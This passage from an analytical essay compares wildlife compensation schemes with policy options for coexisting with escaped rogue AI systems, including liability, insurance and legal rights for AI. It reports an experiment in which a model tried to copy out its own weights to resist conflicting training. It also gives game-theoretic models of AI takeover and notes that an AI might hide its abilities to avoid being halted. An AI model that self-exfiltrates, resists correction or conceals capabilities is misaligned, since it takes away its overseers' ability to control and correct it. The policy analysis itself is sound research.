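1.06^10 ≈ 1.79 and 0.97^10 ≈ 0.74,

or growth of nearly 80 percent against a decline of about a quarter.

The payments may not explain all of the difference. Officials and herders count reproductions by searching for dens in spring, when poaching is easiest, and poachers are unlikely to go where they are searching. Persson and colleagues could not separate the effect of the payments from that of the searches. Finland, with similar reindeer herding but ordinary compensation, had hardly any documented reproductions in its herding area.

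The scheme's success did not last. *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026) examined nearly three decades of the scheme in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county. The scheme cost more as it succeeded, because more wolverines meant more dead reindeer and more monitoring. Swedish law requires yearly adjustments to the payment, but the state left it frozen while its real value fell by about half. The government offered an extra 25,000 kronor, while the Sámi Parliament calculates that the law now requires at least 480,000 kronor per reproduction (University of York, *One of the world's most famous wildlife coexistence schemes falls short*, 2026).

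Milder winters have also made tracks and dens harder to find, and strict documentation rules led officials to reject many clear sightings. Some herders described themselves as "carnivore breeders rather than meat producers", according to SLU's *Crisis for Sweden’s celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026).

Norrbotten's share of the country's documented wolverine reproductions has dropped from two thirds to less than one third. Wolverines have spread south, so the share could have dropped without a decline in the county. Two thirds of the 57 reproductions in 2002 would be 38, and a third of the 125 in 2012 would be 42. The researchers still think that numbers in the county have fallen, but they don't know by how much.

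A newer scheme in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Conservation Area paid villages according to how many lions people saw on their land each month. Over three years, the villages earned more than twice the value of the livestock that lions killed or injured, and a survey found strong support for the scheme, according to CERE's *Using incentive payments to promote human–carnivore coexistence*. Three years is too short to test whether the funding will last, and Sweden's scheme also did well in its early years.

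Copying these schemes for AI would be a mistake, because a payment for each rogue AI system present would reward people for keeping it running. A bounty for each copy deleted would be little better, because anyone with the file could easily make more copies and hand them in. The idea of paying for an outcome rather than a loss does carry over. For example, a government could pay hospitals for restoring their systems within a set time in unannounced drills, which would be harder to fake.

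### How payment schemes break down

Late payment can leave a herder without income for months. Majella National Park in Italy can now pay compensation within 24 hours, according to the European Wilderness Society's *Compensation payments for wolf depredation within 24 hours*. Krafte Holland and colleagues found that slow processing, corruption and below-market awards had weakened schemes in India and Botswana that their evaluators otherwise considered successful.

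People who cannot easily prove a loss may never claim. *The impact of leopards (Panthera pardus) on livestock losses and human injuries* found that in Maharashtra, India, only 8 of 77 resident farming households had failed to report losses to leopards over five years. Among migratory shepherds who had lost animals, 76 percent had not applied for compensation. Some people in the area thought the procedure was too much work for too little money. An agency that counted only claims would greatly underestimate the shepherds' losses.

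Strict checks discourage fraud but make honest claims harder. On Kuku Group Ranch, verification officers from the community visit every incident, photograph each dead animal with its location, and look for tracks and bite marks. Running the scheme takes about a third of its yearly cost of roughly $100,000. The scheme covers damage by any wild species, so a dispute over whether a lion or a hyena made the kill need not delay payment.

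The scheme also deals with moral hazard. It pays 70 percent of an animal's value if the owner took proper care, 35 percent if the night enclosure was below standard, and 23 percent after careless herding. Losses involving negligence fell from 86 percent of claims in 2008 to 49 percent in 2013. Owners may have improved their herding or learned which losses were worth reporting.

Funds can also run short. A snow leopard scheme in Pakistan worked only when tourism brought in enough money. Wisconsin's wolf payments grew over 28 years until they undermined budgets for other endangered species, according to *The price of tolerance* (2009). Neither scheme had a source of money that grew with the losses.

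### When no owner is left to sue

Unlike a herder who loses livestock to a wolf, someone harmed by an escaped AI system could try to sue its developer. But the developer might be bankrupt or abroad, or nobody might know whose system it was. Legal scholars and insurers have proposed several ways to make sure money is available, mainly strict liability for the developer, compulsory insurance, and a pool that the AI industry pays into. These differ most in how useful they remain after a system has escaped.

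Under negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to a pet tiger, whose keeper must pay for a bite no matter how careful he was. He argues that best practice may not be good enough for a technology that nobody fully understands, and that a developer who must pay for any harm has a reason to go beyond the standard precautions, or to wait.

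That incentive works before the system escapes. Afterwards, the developer can pay victims but cannot correct a system it no longer controls. Because each year of damage would add to what it owes, the developer would have a reason to help find the remaining copies, but also to hide evidence that the system was its own.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law on developer liability. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its AI had acted on its own, the defence one would expect after an escape. If several frontier developers helped build the system, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version.

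The model law would leave gaps in a coexistence regime. Weights can circulate for much longer than five years. The law also covers only catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months. Two hundred incidents a year at $1 million each would total $200 million, which is below the property damage threshold, so their victims would have to rely on existing law. The law exempts infrastructure providers, though a company that rented servers to an escaped system might be better placed to stop it than the original developer.

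Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability because of its cost. Many people already have insurance that covers their injuries, and they would pay a second time if companies passed on the price of liability cover. He argues that even if strict liability made AI safer, the people it protects could end up worse off. The objection is strongest for ordinary accidents, because personal policies are much less likely to cover losses from the collapse of a power grid.

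### Damages for a near miss

A company can lose no more than it owns. If $10 billion would bankrupt a developer, a $1 trillion disaster is no worse for its shareholders than a $10 billion one. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as the harm.

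Whether this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the court can spread the trillion-dollar loss over them:

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion each,

which the developer can pay. If there are only 10, each would have to carry $100 billion, ten times what would bankrupt it. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that regulators might have to approve models before release if warnings prove rare.

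### What compulsory insurance adds

A company has little reason to insure against harm unless it could be held liable for it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone will not make developers bear the costs of the harm they cause. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would combine liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

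Before a system escapes, an insurer can test it, charge more for weak safeguards or refuse cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours compulsory cover only for frontier developers and only for specific catastrophic risks. It also warns against letting the largest companies use "captives", which are insurers they own. With a captive, the developer would still be risking its own money, and no outsider would have a reason to check its work.

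The insurance market is not ready for this. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that most of the risk from AI agents is unpriced and falls under existing policies that do not mention AI, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single fault could produce claims from many deployments at once.

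Insurers need much more capital if AI failures happen together than if they happen independently. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. Losses average $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, there will almost never be more than 25 in a year, so an insurer holding $250 million can almost always cover them. If all the companies use the same model, and it has a 1 percent chance a year of failing for everyone at once, losses still average $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion when it fails.

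If an AI system escaped, insurers would probably withdraw. Policies usually run for a year, and few insurers would renew one against a system known to be loose and doing damage. Trout and colleagues note that terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this collapse froze construction and grounded aviation. Victims might still be able to insure against small, scattered losses, as farmers can against wolves, but cover for the worst loss could disappear just as people began to need it.

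### A pool that outlives the developer

An industry pool could keep paying compensation after the responsible company no longer exists. The nuclear industry has a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its members, called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests encouraging frontier AI developers to form one. If they refused, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, which would force insurers to offer cover.

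Members of a mutual have a reason to watch one another, because each pays for the others' mistakes. But sharing losses can also weaken the incentive to be careful. With ten equal members, a company bears only a tenth of any loss it causes, unless the pool charges riskier members more. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that insurance in general settles who pays but invites moral hazard unless liability depends on whether a company verified its safeguards.

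The pool's main advantage after an escape is that it can pay victims without finding the culprit. Kuku Group Ranch pays for damage by any wild species, and a pool could likewise pay for any severe attack on, say, a hospital's computers, whether it came from a rogue AI, a criminal or a foreign state. This broader coverage would cost more, and AI companies would object to paying for other people's crimes, so taxpayers might have to contribute. But if the pool covered only AI attacks, the hospital would have to prove that an AI was responsible, with evidence that may be on someone else's machines. The pool could still pay less to a hospital that had kept no backups.

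### Losses larger than the fund

Suppose a compensation pool holds $20 billion. Losses of $0.2 billion a year would take a century to empty it, even if nobody added to it. After a disaster costing $1 trillion, the pool could pay victims two cents for every dollar they had lost.

Governments can raise the limit on how much compensation is available. Trout and colleagues propose public backstops for the most extreme risks, along with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. But direct damage may be only a small part of the loss. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. No fund could compensate everyone who lost work or trade in such a slump.

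Compensation also requires part of the economy to remain undamaged. Swedish taxpayers can pay reindeer herders for living with wolverines because the wolverines do not harm the taxpayers. The largest published estimate of the cost of a loss of control, $550 trillion, is several times the world's annual output. Nobody would be outside a disaster of that size to pay for it, and money could not compensate the people who died.

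The Price-Anderson Act caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident, but the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because developers would no longer have a financial reason to prevent losses above it. With or without a cap, a compensation fund can do little about the worst case once it has happened. It could do more by spending part of its money beforehand on manual controls and backups for power companies and hospitals that cannot afford them.

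## Trade, contracts and legal rights for AI systems

An AI system can read a contract, ask for better terms and deliver the work. If people could neither control nor remove such a system, they might still be able to offer it more than it could gain by force. The research on carnivores does not help with this part of a coexistence regime, because wolves learn from what people do to them but cannot make agreements, such as leaving lambs alone in return for a weekly carcass.

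The fullest proposal of this kind comes from Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their aim is to keep people safe, and their argument applies whether or not an AI is conscious, as long as it acts as if it pursued goals, has goals that conflict with people's, and can anticipate what people will do.

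### Why current law points towards conflict

Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner may retrain or delete it, keep whatever it earns and forbid it to deal with anyone else. A company has good reason to replace a model whose goals only partly match its own, and the courts and the police would support the company. An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to resist, because being deleted would prevent it from achieving that goal.

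Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and the AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. People attack by trying to permanently shut down or retrain the AI, and the AI attacks by trying to permanently disempower or destroy people. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first and people's second.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
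| **AI ignores** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at this stage. Salib and Goldstein accept that human-AI relations could resemble a more forgiving game, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

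Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. The sanctions on AI variants discussed earlier have the same weakness if a variant expects people to delete it no matter how it behaves.

There is some evidence, from an artificial setting, that models resist changes to their goals. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, cites a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, after the model learned of training that conflicted with its existing values, it tried to copy out its own weights 35 to 80 percent of the time when given the opportunity. Without that information, it did so 0.5 percent of the time. Sekatskaya concludes that coercion drives AI systems to deceive and that a social contract should replace it. However, the experiment did not test whether a contract would have changed the model's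 behaviour.

### Why a right not to be shut down is not enough

One remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it or rewrite its goals, though its owner could still make it work full time for people. Salib and Goldstein model this by giving people the option to exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and giving the AI the option to obey.

| | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
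| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 3,000 |

The remedy works with these numbers because the AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, even though people still do better by exploiting it. But the peace lasts only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

It is also fragile. The right in effect transfers some amount *t* from people to the AI, out of the 5,000 that people would otherwise have had. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000. People prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if 5,000 − *t* is more than 3,000, so *t* must be less than 2,000. Anything between those limits will do. But if attacking an unresisting opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, people's condition becomes

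3,999 − *t* > 3,000, or *t* < 999,

while the AI still needs more than 1,000. No transfer satisfies both, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma and just as dangerous.

The promise is also hard to believe. Any protection for the AI requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. The temptation might be especially strong if they expected the AI to grow stronger, since a party that is losing its lead has a reason to strike while it can still win. An AI that foresaw this would gain little from the right.

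### How repeated trade could outweigh an attack

Unlike a bare right to exist, contracts create value for both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's model of an ordinary sale, the buyer and the seller each do better by cheating unless a court can make the cheater pay damages. In the payoffs below, the buyer's comes first.

| Outcome | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
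| Buyer takes the goods without paying | 5; 0 | 2; 2 |
| Seller takes the money without delivering | 0; 5 | 2; 2 |
| Both perform | 3; 3 | 3; 3 |

With a contract, cheating has a payoff of 2 and honest dealing has a payoff of 3, so both sides keep the agreement. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. People and the AI could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

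A single sale is worth only 3, against 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while sales can continue. Salib and Goldstein calculate that trade overtakes attack after

5,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 1,667 sales.

From then on each side would lose by attacking a partner that was willing to trade.

That calculation ignores any chance that the trading will stop. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general just mean more sales were needed, but this holds only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a fixed chance after each sale that no more will follow. The expected number of sales is then 1 divided by that chance, and their total value exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below

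3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.06 percent.

With one sale a day, this allows about a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end, but with one sale a year the relationship would have to be almost permanent. Frequent small deals therefore do more for peace than rare ones of the same size. An AI that expected to stop needing people soon might break the peace before then. A government that looked only four years ahead would also prefer to seize everything now, because it would count only 1,460 daily sales, worth 4,380.

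Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the best choice, because it brings 1,000 instead of nothing. The more valuable the trade, the less trust it requires. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks people are at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein see the law as a way to build this trust, since granting AI systems rights would show that people intend to trade.

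They also cite evidence from human affairs. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but none involves a trading partner that might soon be able to do all of the other's work itself.

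### The rights an AI would need, and some it should not have

Contracts would be of little use to an AI if anyone could confiscate what it earned, so Salib and Goldstein add a right to own property. They also add a right to sue over deliberate damage, because otherwise people could get a good price from an AI by threatening to destroy it. Corporations, which are not human either, already have all these rights.

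Guive Assadi argues for AI property rights on the grounds that an AI that owns things depends on the rules that protect owners, which gives it a reason not to break those rules by seizing what people own. This should work best where many separate AI systems hold property, since each could be robbed next by a group that had just robbed people. A single system with many loyal copies would face less of that risk.

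Giving AI systems some of the rights humans have would make them more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to self-improvement because a sudden jump in ability could make attacking humans worthwhile again. They oppose a general right to privacy because people need to know how capable a system is. They also oppose a right to reproduce because copying a program takes almost no effort. They make no strong prediction about the right to vote or free speech, noting that foreign companies trade successfully without either.

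Once an AI has property and a business to lose, the law can punish it in proportion to its offences. It could lose money for a small offence and access to whole markets for a serious one. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AIs to report how they use computing power, and banning them from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how far an offence moved the AI towards ungovernable power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

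These duties would be hard to enforce against an escaped system. If people could stop a rogue AI from copying itself, they would already have regained most of the control they had lost. They could close its bank accounts and refuse to honour its contracts, but that would matter only if the AI valued lawful business more than whatever it could obtain on hijacked machines. They would also have to decide which system or copies they were contracting with. Salib and Goldstein treat the AI as one actor and leave open how to tell one AI system from another, but a contract with one copy would give people little protection if a thousand others did not consider themselves bound by it.

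Legal rights could also reward escape. If only systems that had broken free could own property, every obedient system would have a reason to break free. Granting rights by type of system, before any escape, would avoid that incentive.

### Which AI systems the argument covers

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems of moderate power, a very wide range around human ability. People can reliably control weaker systems without offering them anything. Legal rights would not change the behavior of an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their work. If the first AIs considered for rights were that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, humans would die whether or not they granted those rights.

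A rogue AI that has spread too far to be recalled is at least moderately powerful on this scale. Salib and Goldstein don't count a system as weak if it can copy itself across the internet or persuade people to help it, however modest its other abilities. Their proposal is therefore relevant to many of the systems a coexistence regime would have to deal with.

Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could backfire. A moderately powerful AI could trade peacefully for years and use the proceeds to become strong enough to win a war easily. People might have won if the war had come earlier. Salib and Goldstein think this outcome is less likely than the opposite, mainly because in their model the alternative to rights is immediate conflict. If the model is wrong about that, and the two sides would have avoided a major attack without rights, then granting rights could add to the danger.

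### When an AI would rather trade than steal

A right to trade gives an AI a lawful way to get what it wants, but it may still be better off stealing. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people and needs zinc that they own, which it can either buy or steal. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

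The AI trades only if two conditions hold:

- The punishment must be severe enough that theft followed by punishment is worse for the AI than trade.
- The punishment must be credible, meaning that it costs people less than letting the theft stand.

Thompson optimistically assumes that people always know who stole the zinc. Suppose that unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, punished theft is worth −20, and trade is worth 6. If people identify the thief with probability *q*, theft is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* on average, so trade is better for the AI only if *q* is above about 13 percent. If punished theft is worth −2 instead, people have to catch the AI more than a third of the time.

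Threats to punish small thefts are hard to make credible. If a sanction costs $5 million to impose, nobody would impose it over a loss of $1 million, so an AI could steal $1 million at a time, hundreds of times a year, without being punished. Shops deal with this by prosecuting every shoplifter, even when the case costs more than the goods. A regime for AI would likewise have to commit in advance to punishing every theft, and accept a loss on the early cases to deter later thefts.

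Thompson's sanctions model also assumes that the AI can buy zinc lawfully. Current law doesn't allow that, and an AI that can't trade lawfully would gain nothing by avoiding punishment. The model therefore needs something like the rights Salib and Goldstein propose before it can work.

If an AI is too strong for anyone to punish, Thompson argues that its own interests may still restrain it. Where several such systems controlled different territories, people could take their work elsewhere, so each system would have a reason to take less. A single dominant AI would have a reason to keep people productive. Suppose it could seize 100 units now and get only 10 a year afterwards, or take 40 every year. Taking 40 is better if

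discount factor × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

that is, if the AI values next year's goods at two thirds or more of this year's. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient, and warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could make powerful ones more predatory.

Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay instead. Thompson borrows this case from the economist Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only what they need to survive, there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet.

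These are arguments against total ruin, and Thompson acknowledges that people fare worse at each step. The dominant AI would be a "rational autocrat", and Thompson accepts that its rule could amount to slavery. It would limit the harm it did, but would choose the limit itself and could change it. The argument also depends on the AI wanting what people produce.

### Peace that leaves people worse off

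War wastes resources, so two rational parties can usually find a peaceful division they both prefer. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and an AI would destroy 20 percent of everything, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over. If the AI instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, its expected share is 0.95 × 80 = 76 percent, and people's is 4 percent. Peace is still possible, but people might have to settle for little more than 4 percent.

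Mohseni therefore asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. The answer depends mainly on three quantities, each a number between 0 and 1:

- Independence is the share of its productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation.
- The share people need is the fraction of all resources that would make them as well off as they were before AI.
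- The cost people can impose is what the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources at full productivity.

Suppose people need 0.2 of the resources and sustaining their work takes less than that. If the AI gives them this share and they cooperate, it keeps the other 0.8 at full productivity and produces 0.8. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces an amount equal to its independence. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore gains from this deal only while its independence is below 0.8.

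At an independence of 0.95, the AI would produce 0.95 alone and only 0.8 by trading. People would have to make refusal more expensive. If they could impose a cost of 0.16, refusing would leave the AI with 0.79, and it would accept. The general condition is

share people need < (1 − independence) + cost people can impose,

which here means a cost above 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15. If the AI were completely independent, the cost would have to exceed 0.2. The AI would then be paying people to avoid damage and would be better off if they did not exist, so Mohseni doesn't call the relationship mutualism.

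In Mohseni's analysis, an AI that becomes ten times as productive both with and without people is no more independent of them, so it has the same reason to trade as before. But the damage people can do to it counts for less, because Mohseni measures that damage relative to the AI's output. Damage of 20 units is 0.2 of an output of 100 but only 0.02 of an output of 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could impose such a loss by crippling production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency. Most ordinary computing doesn't use these chips, so people would lose less than the AI. In Mohseni's terms, though, the system would have to keep pace with the AI's growth, and it would not affect chips already in use. A false alarm could also start the conflict the system was meant to prevent.

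Even when a good bargain is possible, people may not get it. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get by refusing, if that was more. Suppose sustaining their work takes a share of 0.05 and refusing would leave them with even less. Their welfare would then be about 35 percent of what it was before AI, according to the formula in Mohseni's calculations. They would accept the deal because refusing would be worse, and an observer who counted only attacks would consider the regime a success.

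The share people need can also change. If AI makes the resources people hold more productive, people can live as well as before on less. In the same formula, a needed share of 0.2 means that those resources have become five times as productive. If they became more than 20 times as productive, the needed share would fall below 0.05. Trade could then again leave people no worse off than before AI, even at an independence of 0.95, as long as sustaining their work also took less than 0.05.

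### Comparative advantage and the price of human work

The usual reply is that people can sell their work even to an AI that is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein explain why with an example. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty $300 to do them, though Betty takes twice as long. Betty has a comparative advantage at taxes because she gives up less by doing them. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

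In "We don't trade with ants", Katja Grace disputes the common claim that advanced AI will have no more reason to trade with us than we have to trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do many useful things for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach, and that the main reason we don't hire them is that we can't communicate with them. An AI could communicate with us and so could make agreements with us, which is why the comparison with ants fails, as does the one with wolves.

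But being able to negotiate doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI is short of energy, a worker saves it 2 kilowatt-hours a day, and keeping the worker alive and housed takes 5 kilowatt-hours a day. Hiring the worker would leave the AI 3 kilowatt-hours a day worse off. If the AI is short of chips instead, the worker uses none of what it lacks and may be well worth hiring. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit, as does the economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument for lasting human jobs they adopt. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, for example with fusion, and so become short of something that people don't consume.

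Mohseni's condition limits what the reply can prove. Comparative advantage means that human cooperation adds something, so independence is below 1. But people can keep their former standard of living only if their cooperation adds more than the share they need. Competition among AI systems for human partners could raise people's pay, but only up to the value of what they contribute. They earn that full value only if they control something the AI systems can't buy more cheaply from someone else.

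Mohseni recalls that when tractors and motor vehicles replaced working horses and mules in the United States, most of the population disappeared. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

If an AI no longer needs people and they can't impose a significant cost on it, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni represents alignment as the weight the AI gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 for none to 1 for complete devotion. For a fully independent AI, the required weight is at least

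(capability × share people need) ÷ (capability × share people need + people's welfare before AI).

Capability here is how much of its goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources. In Mohseni's calculations, people's welfare before AI is about 0.63. If people need a share of 0.2, the minimum alignment rises with capability as follows:

| Capability | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
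| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

The units are arbitrary, so the trend matters more than any single figure. A more capable AI sacrifices more when it leaves resources to people, because it could do more with those resources itself. If it always wants more, as an AI that collects prime numbers would, it has to care about people almost perfectly to accept that sacrifice. The assumption that the AI always wants more, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, could be false.

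If an AI's goal can be fully met, extra resources eventually become worthless to it, and moderate alignment may be enough. Moderate alignment may also be enough if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows. In the table's example, if the share people need fell from 0.2 to 0.02 and then to 0.002 as capability rose from 1 to 10 and then to 100, the minimum alignment would stay at 0.24. Mohseni doubts this could continue forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

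This makes the type of goal an important design choice. A developer who can't make a system care deeply about people might still be able to give it a task that can be finished. However, the developer has to do this before the system escapes, and even an agent with a modest goal could keep collecting resources to stop anyone from undoing its work.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

Matthew Barnett responds to the worry about independence by arguing, as Mohseni reports it, that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who want only material comfort need few resources, and an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have.

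Mohseni largely agrees in cases where the AI can get everything it wants elsewhere. If bargaining failed, the partnership would end, but people would lose nothing else and could carry on as they had before AI. Many rogue systems might be like this, active on the same networks as people but mostly uninterested in them.

Barnett's point is much weaker against an AI that wants the same resources as people. It could outbid them for land, electricity and materials until they could no longer afford enough, without attacking anyone. It could also cause harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests people might pay an indifferent AI to stop such harm, but they could do so only if they had something it wanted.

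People may also want more than comfort. If they value being able to correct the AI, Mohseni finds that some alignment is necessary even when its goal is limited, because correction could stop it from reaching the goal. When the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power, the required level is at least

(chance of correction × value of the goal to the AI) ÷ (chance of correction × value of the goal to the AI + weight people put on control).

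If the goal is worth 1 and the weight is 0.2, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept full human control that would lead to a correction 20 percent of the time. If control would lead to a correction 80 percent of the time, it needs at least 0.8. It is therefore harder to get such an AI to accept more effective oversight.

### Commitments made while people still have leverage

Since independence weakens people's position, they might do better to settle the terms early. Mohseni models two periods and lets people halt the AI's development between them. Suppose halting leaves people with 60 and the AI with 100. If development continues, the AI could give people 70 and keep 200, but by then it will be strong enough to give them only 30. People who foresee this will halt development, leaving both sides with less than they could have had. If the AI could make a promise of 70 that it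 could not break, people would do better to let development continue.

The difficulty is holding the AI to its promise, since it might later outwit whoever enforced the agreement. Who should enforce it is a separate problem. People can also expect worse terms the longer they wait to negotiate. Once an AI has escaped beyond recall, they can no longer use the option of halting it, which gave it a reason to promise anything.

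Salib and Goldstein would also rather grant rights too soon than too late. Granting rights to a system that people could still dominate shows that they are serious, because they give something up by doing it. It may also be hard to tell when an AI has become powerful enough to need rights, since Mohseni notes that even an aligned system might hide its ability to avoid being halted.

The main objection to early rights is that they could be impossible to take back. Salib and Goldstein reply that after an attempted takeover people would unite against AI systems, and legal rights would probably not stop them. But if people would cancel every AI's rights after one system attacked, an AI could not protect its rights just by staying peaceful. People could make those rights more credible by promising to punish only the systems responsible, but they could keep that promise only if they could identify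 those systems.

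## Who monitors, who decides and who bears the losses

Fences, penalties and payments work only if someone notices the damage and has the authority to act on it, and if the people nearby go along with the rules. Europe's wolf policy has had problems with all three, even where the rules looked sound.

### Small losses on average, heavy ones for a few

Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimate that wolves kill about 56,000 domestic animals a year in the European Union, out of 279 million. That is an average yearly risk of 0.02 percent. At that rate, a farmer with 400 sheep would lose

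400 × 0.0002 = 0.08 sheep a year,

or one every 12 or 13 years. A farmer who loses 20 a year has 250 times the average loss. The average is low partly because it includes millions of animals that live nowhere near a wolf.

European governments pay about €17 million a year in compensation for damage by wolves, roughly four cents for each inhabitant of the EU. Most people can enjoy the idea of wolves in the forest at little expense, while the losses may put heavy pressure on a few animal owners and villages.

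People's anger at wolves is a poor guide to the damage wolves do. In north-western Spain, some communities accept heavy losses of horses as normal. In Sweden, wolves kill only around ten hunting dogs a year, yet the conflict over these deaths is intense. French sheep farming was in decline partly because France had stopped protecting its farmers from New Zealand lamb. Wolves returned in 1992 and became a political scapegoat for the decline. Far-right parties in Germany and Denmark have since presented the wolf as a threat to rural people whom their governments abandoned.

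Losses under an AI regime could be uneven in the same way. Many people might gain a little from lax rules while a few hospitals or towns suffered most of the attacks. The regime's managers would need to measure the losses directly instead of relying on complaints.

### Whether legal killing buys tolerance

Governments often let people kill some wolves in the hope that they will tolerate the rest and poach fewer. Sweden told the European Commission that it needed limited hunting to win local acceptance. Finland gave preventing illegal killing as a reason for its hunt in the winter of 2015–2016, which had a quota of 46 wolves out of a population of 250.

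*Blood does not buy goodwill* (Chapron and Treves, 2016) tested this idea in Wisconsin and Michigan, which gained and lost the authority to cull wolves several times from 2003 onwards as federal rules and court decisions changed. The study compared how fast the wolf population grew with and without that authority, after allowing for the wolves the states had killed.

*Correction to ‘Blood does not buy goodwill’*, which fixed data misaligned by a year, reports that the yearly growth rate of wolf populations fell from 0.17 to 0.12 in Wisconsin and from 0.15 to 0.10 in Michigan when culling was allowed. The correction raised the probability that growth was slower from 83 to 92 percent. In a population of 500, the difference is 25 to 30 wolves a year. Chapron and Treves attribute the slower growth to poaching, and suggest that when a government kills wolves, each wolf seems less valuable.

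They inferred this poaching from the missing growth and did not observe it. Olson, Crimmins and colleagues (2017), in *Flawed analysis and unconvincing interpretation*, object that wolf numbers rose throughout the period and nearly all the years with culling came late, so crowding could have slowed growth in those same years. They also doubt that public opinion of wolves could have changed with each court ruling. They cite earlier work on the fates of individual wolves that found less illegal killing when owners had more access to legal culling.

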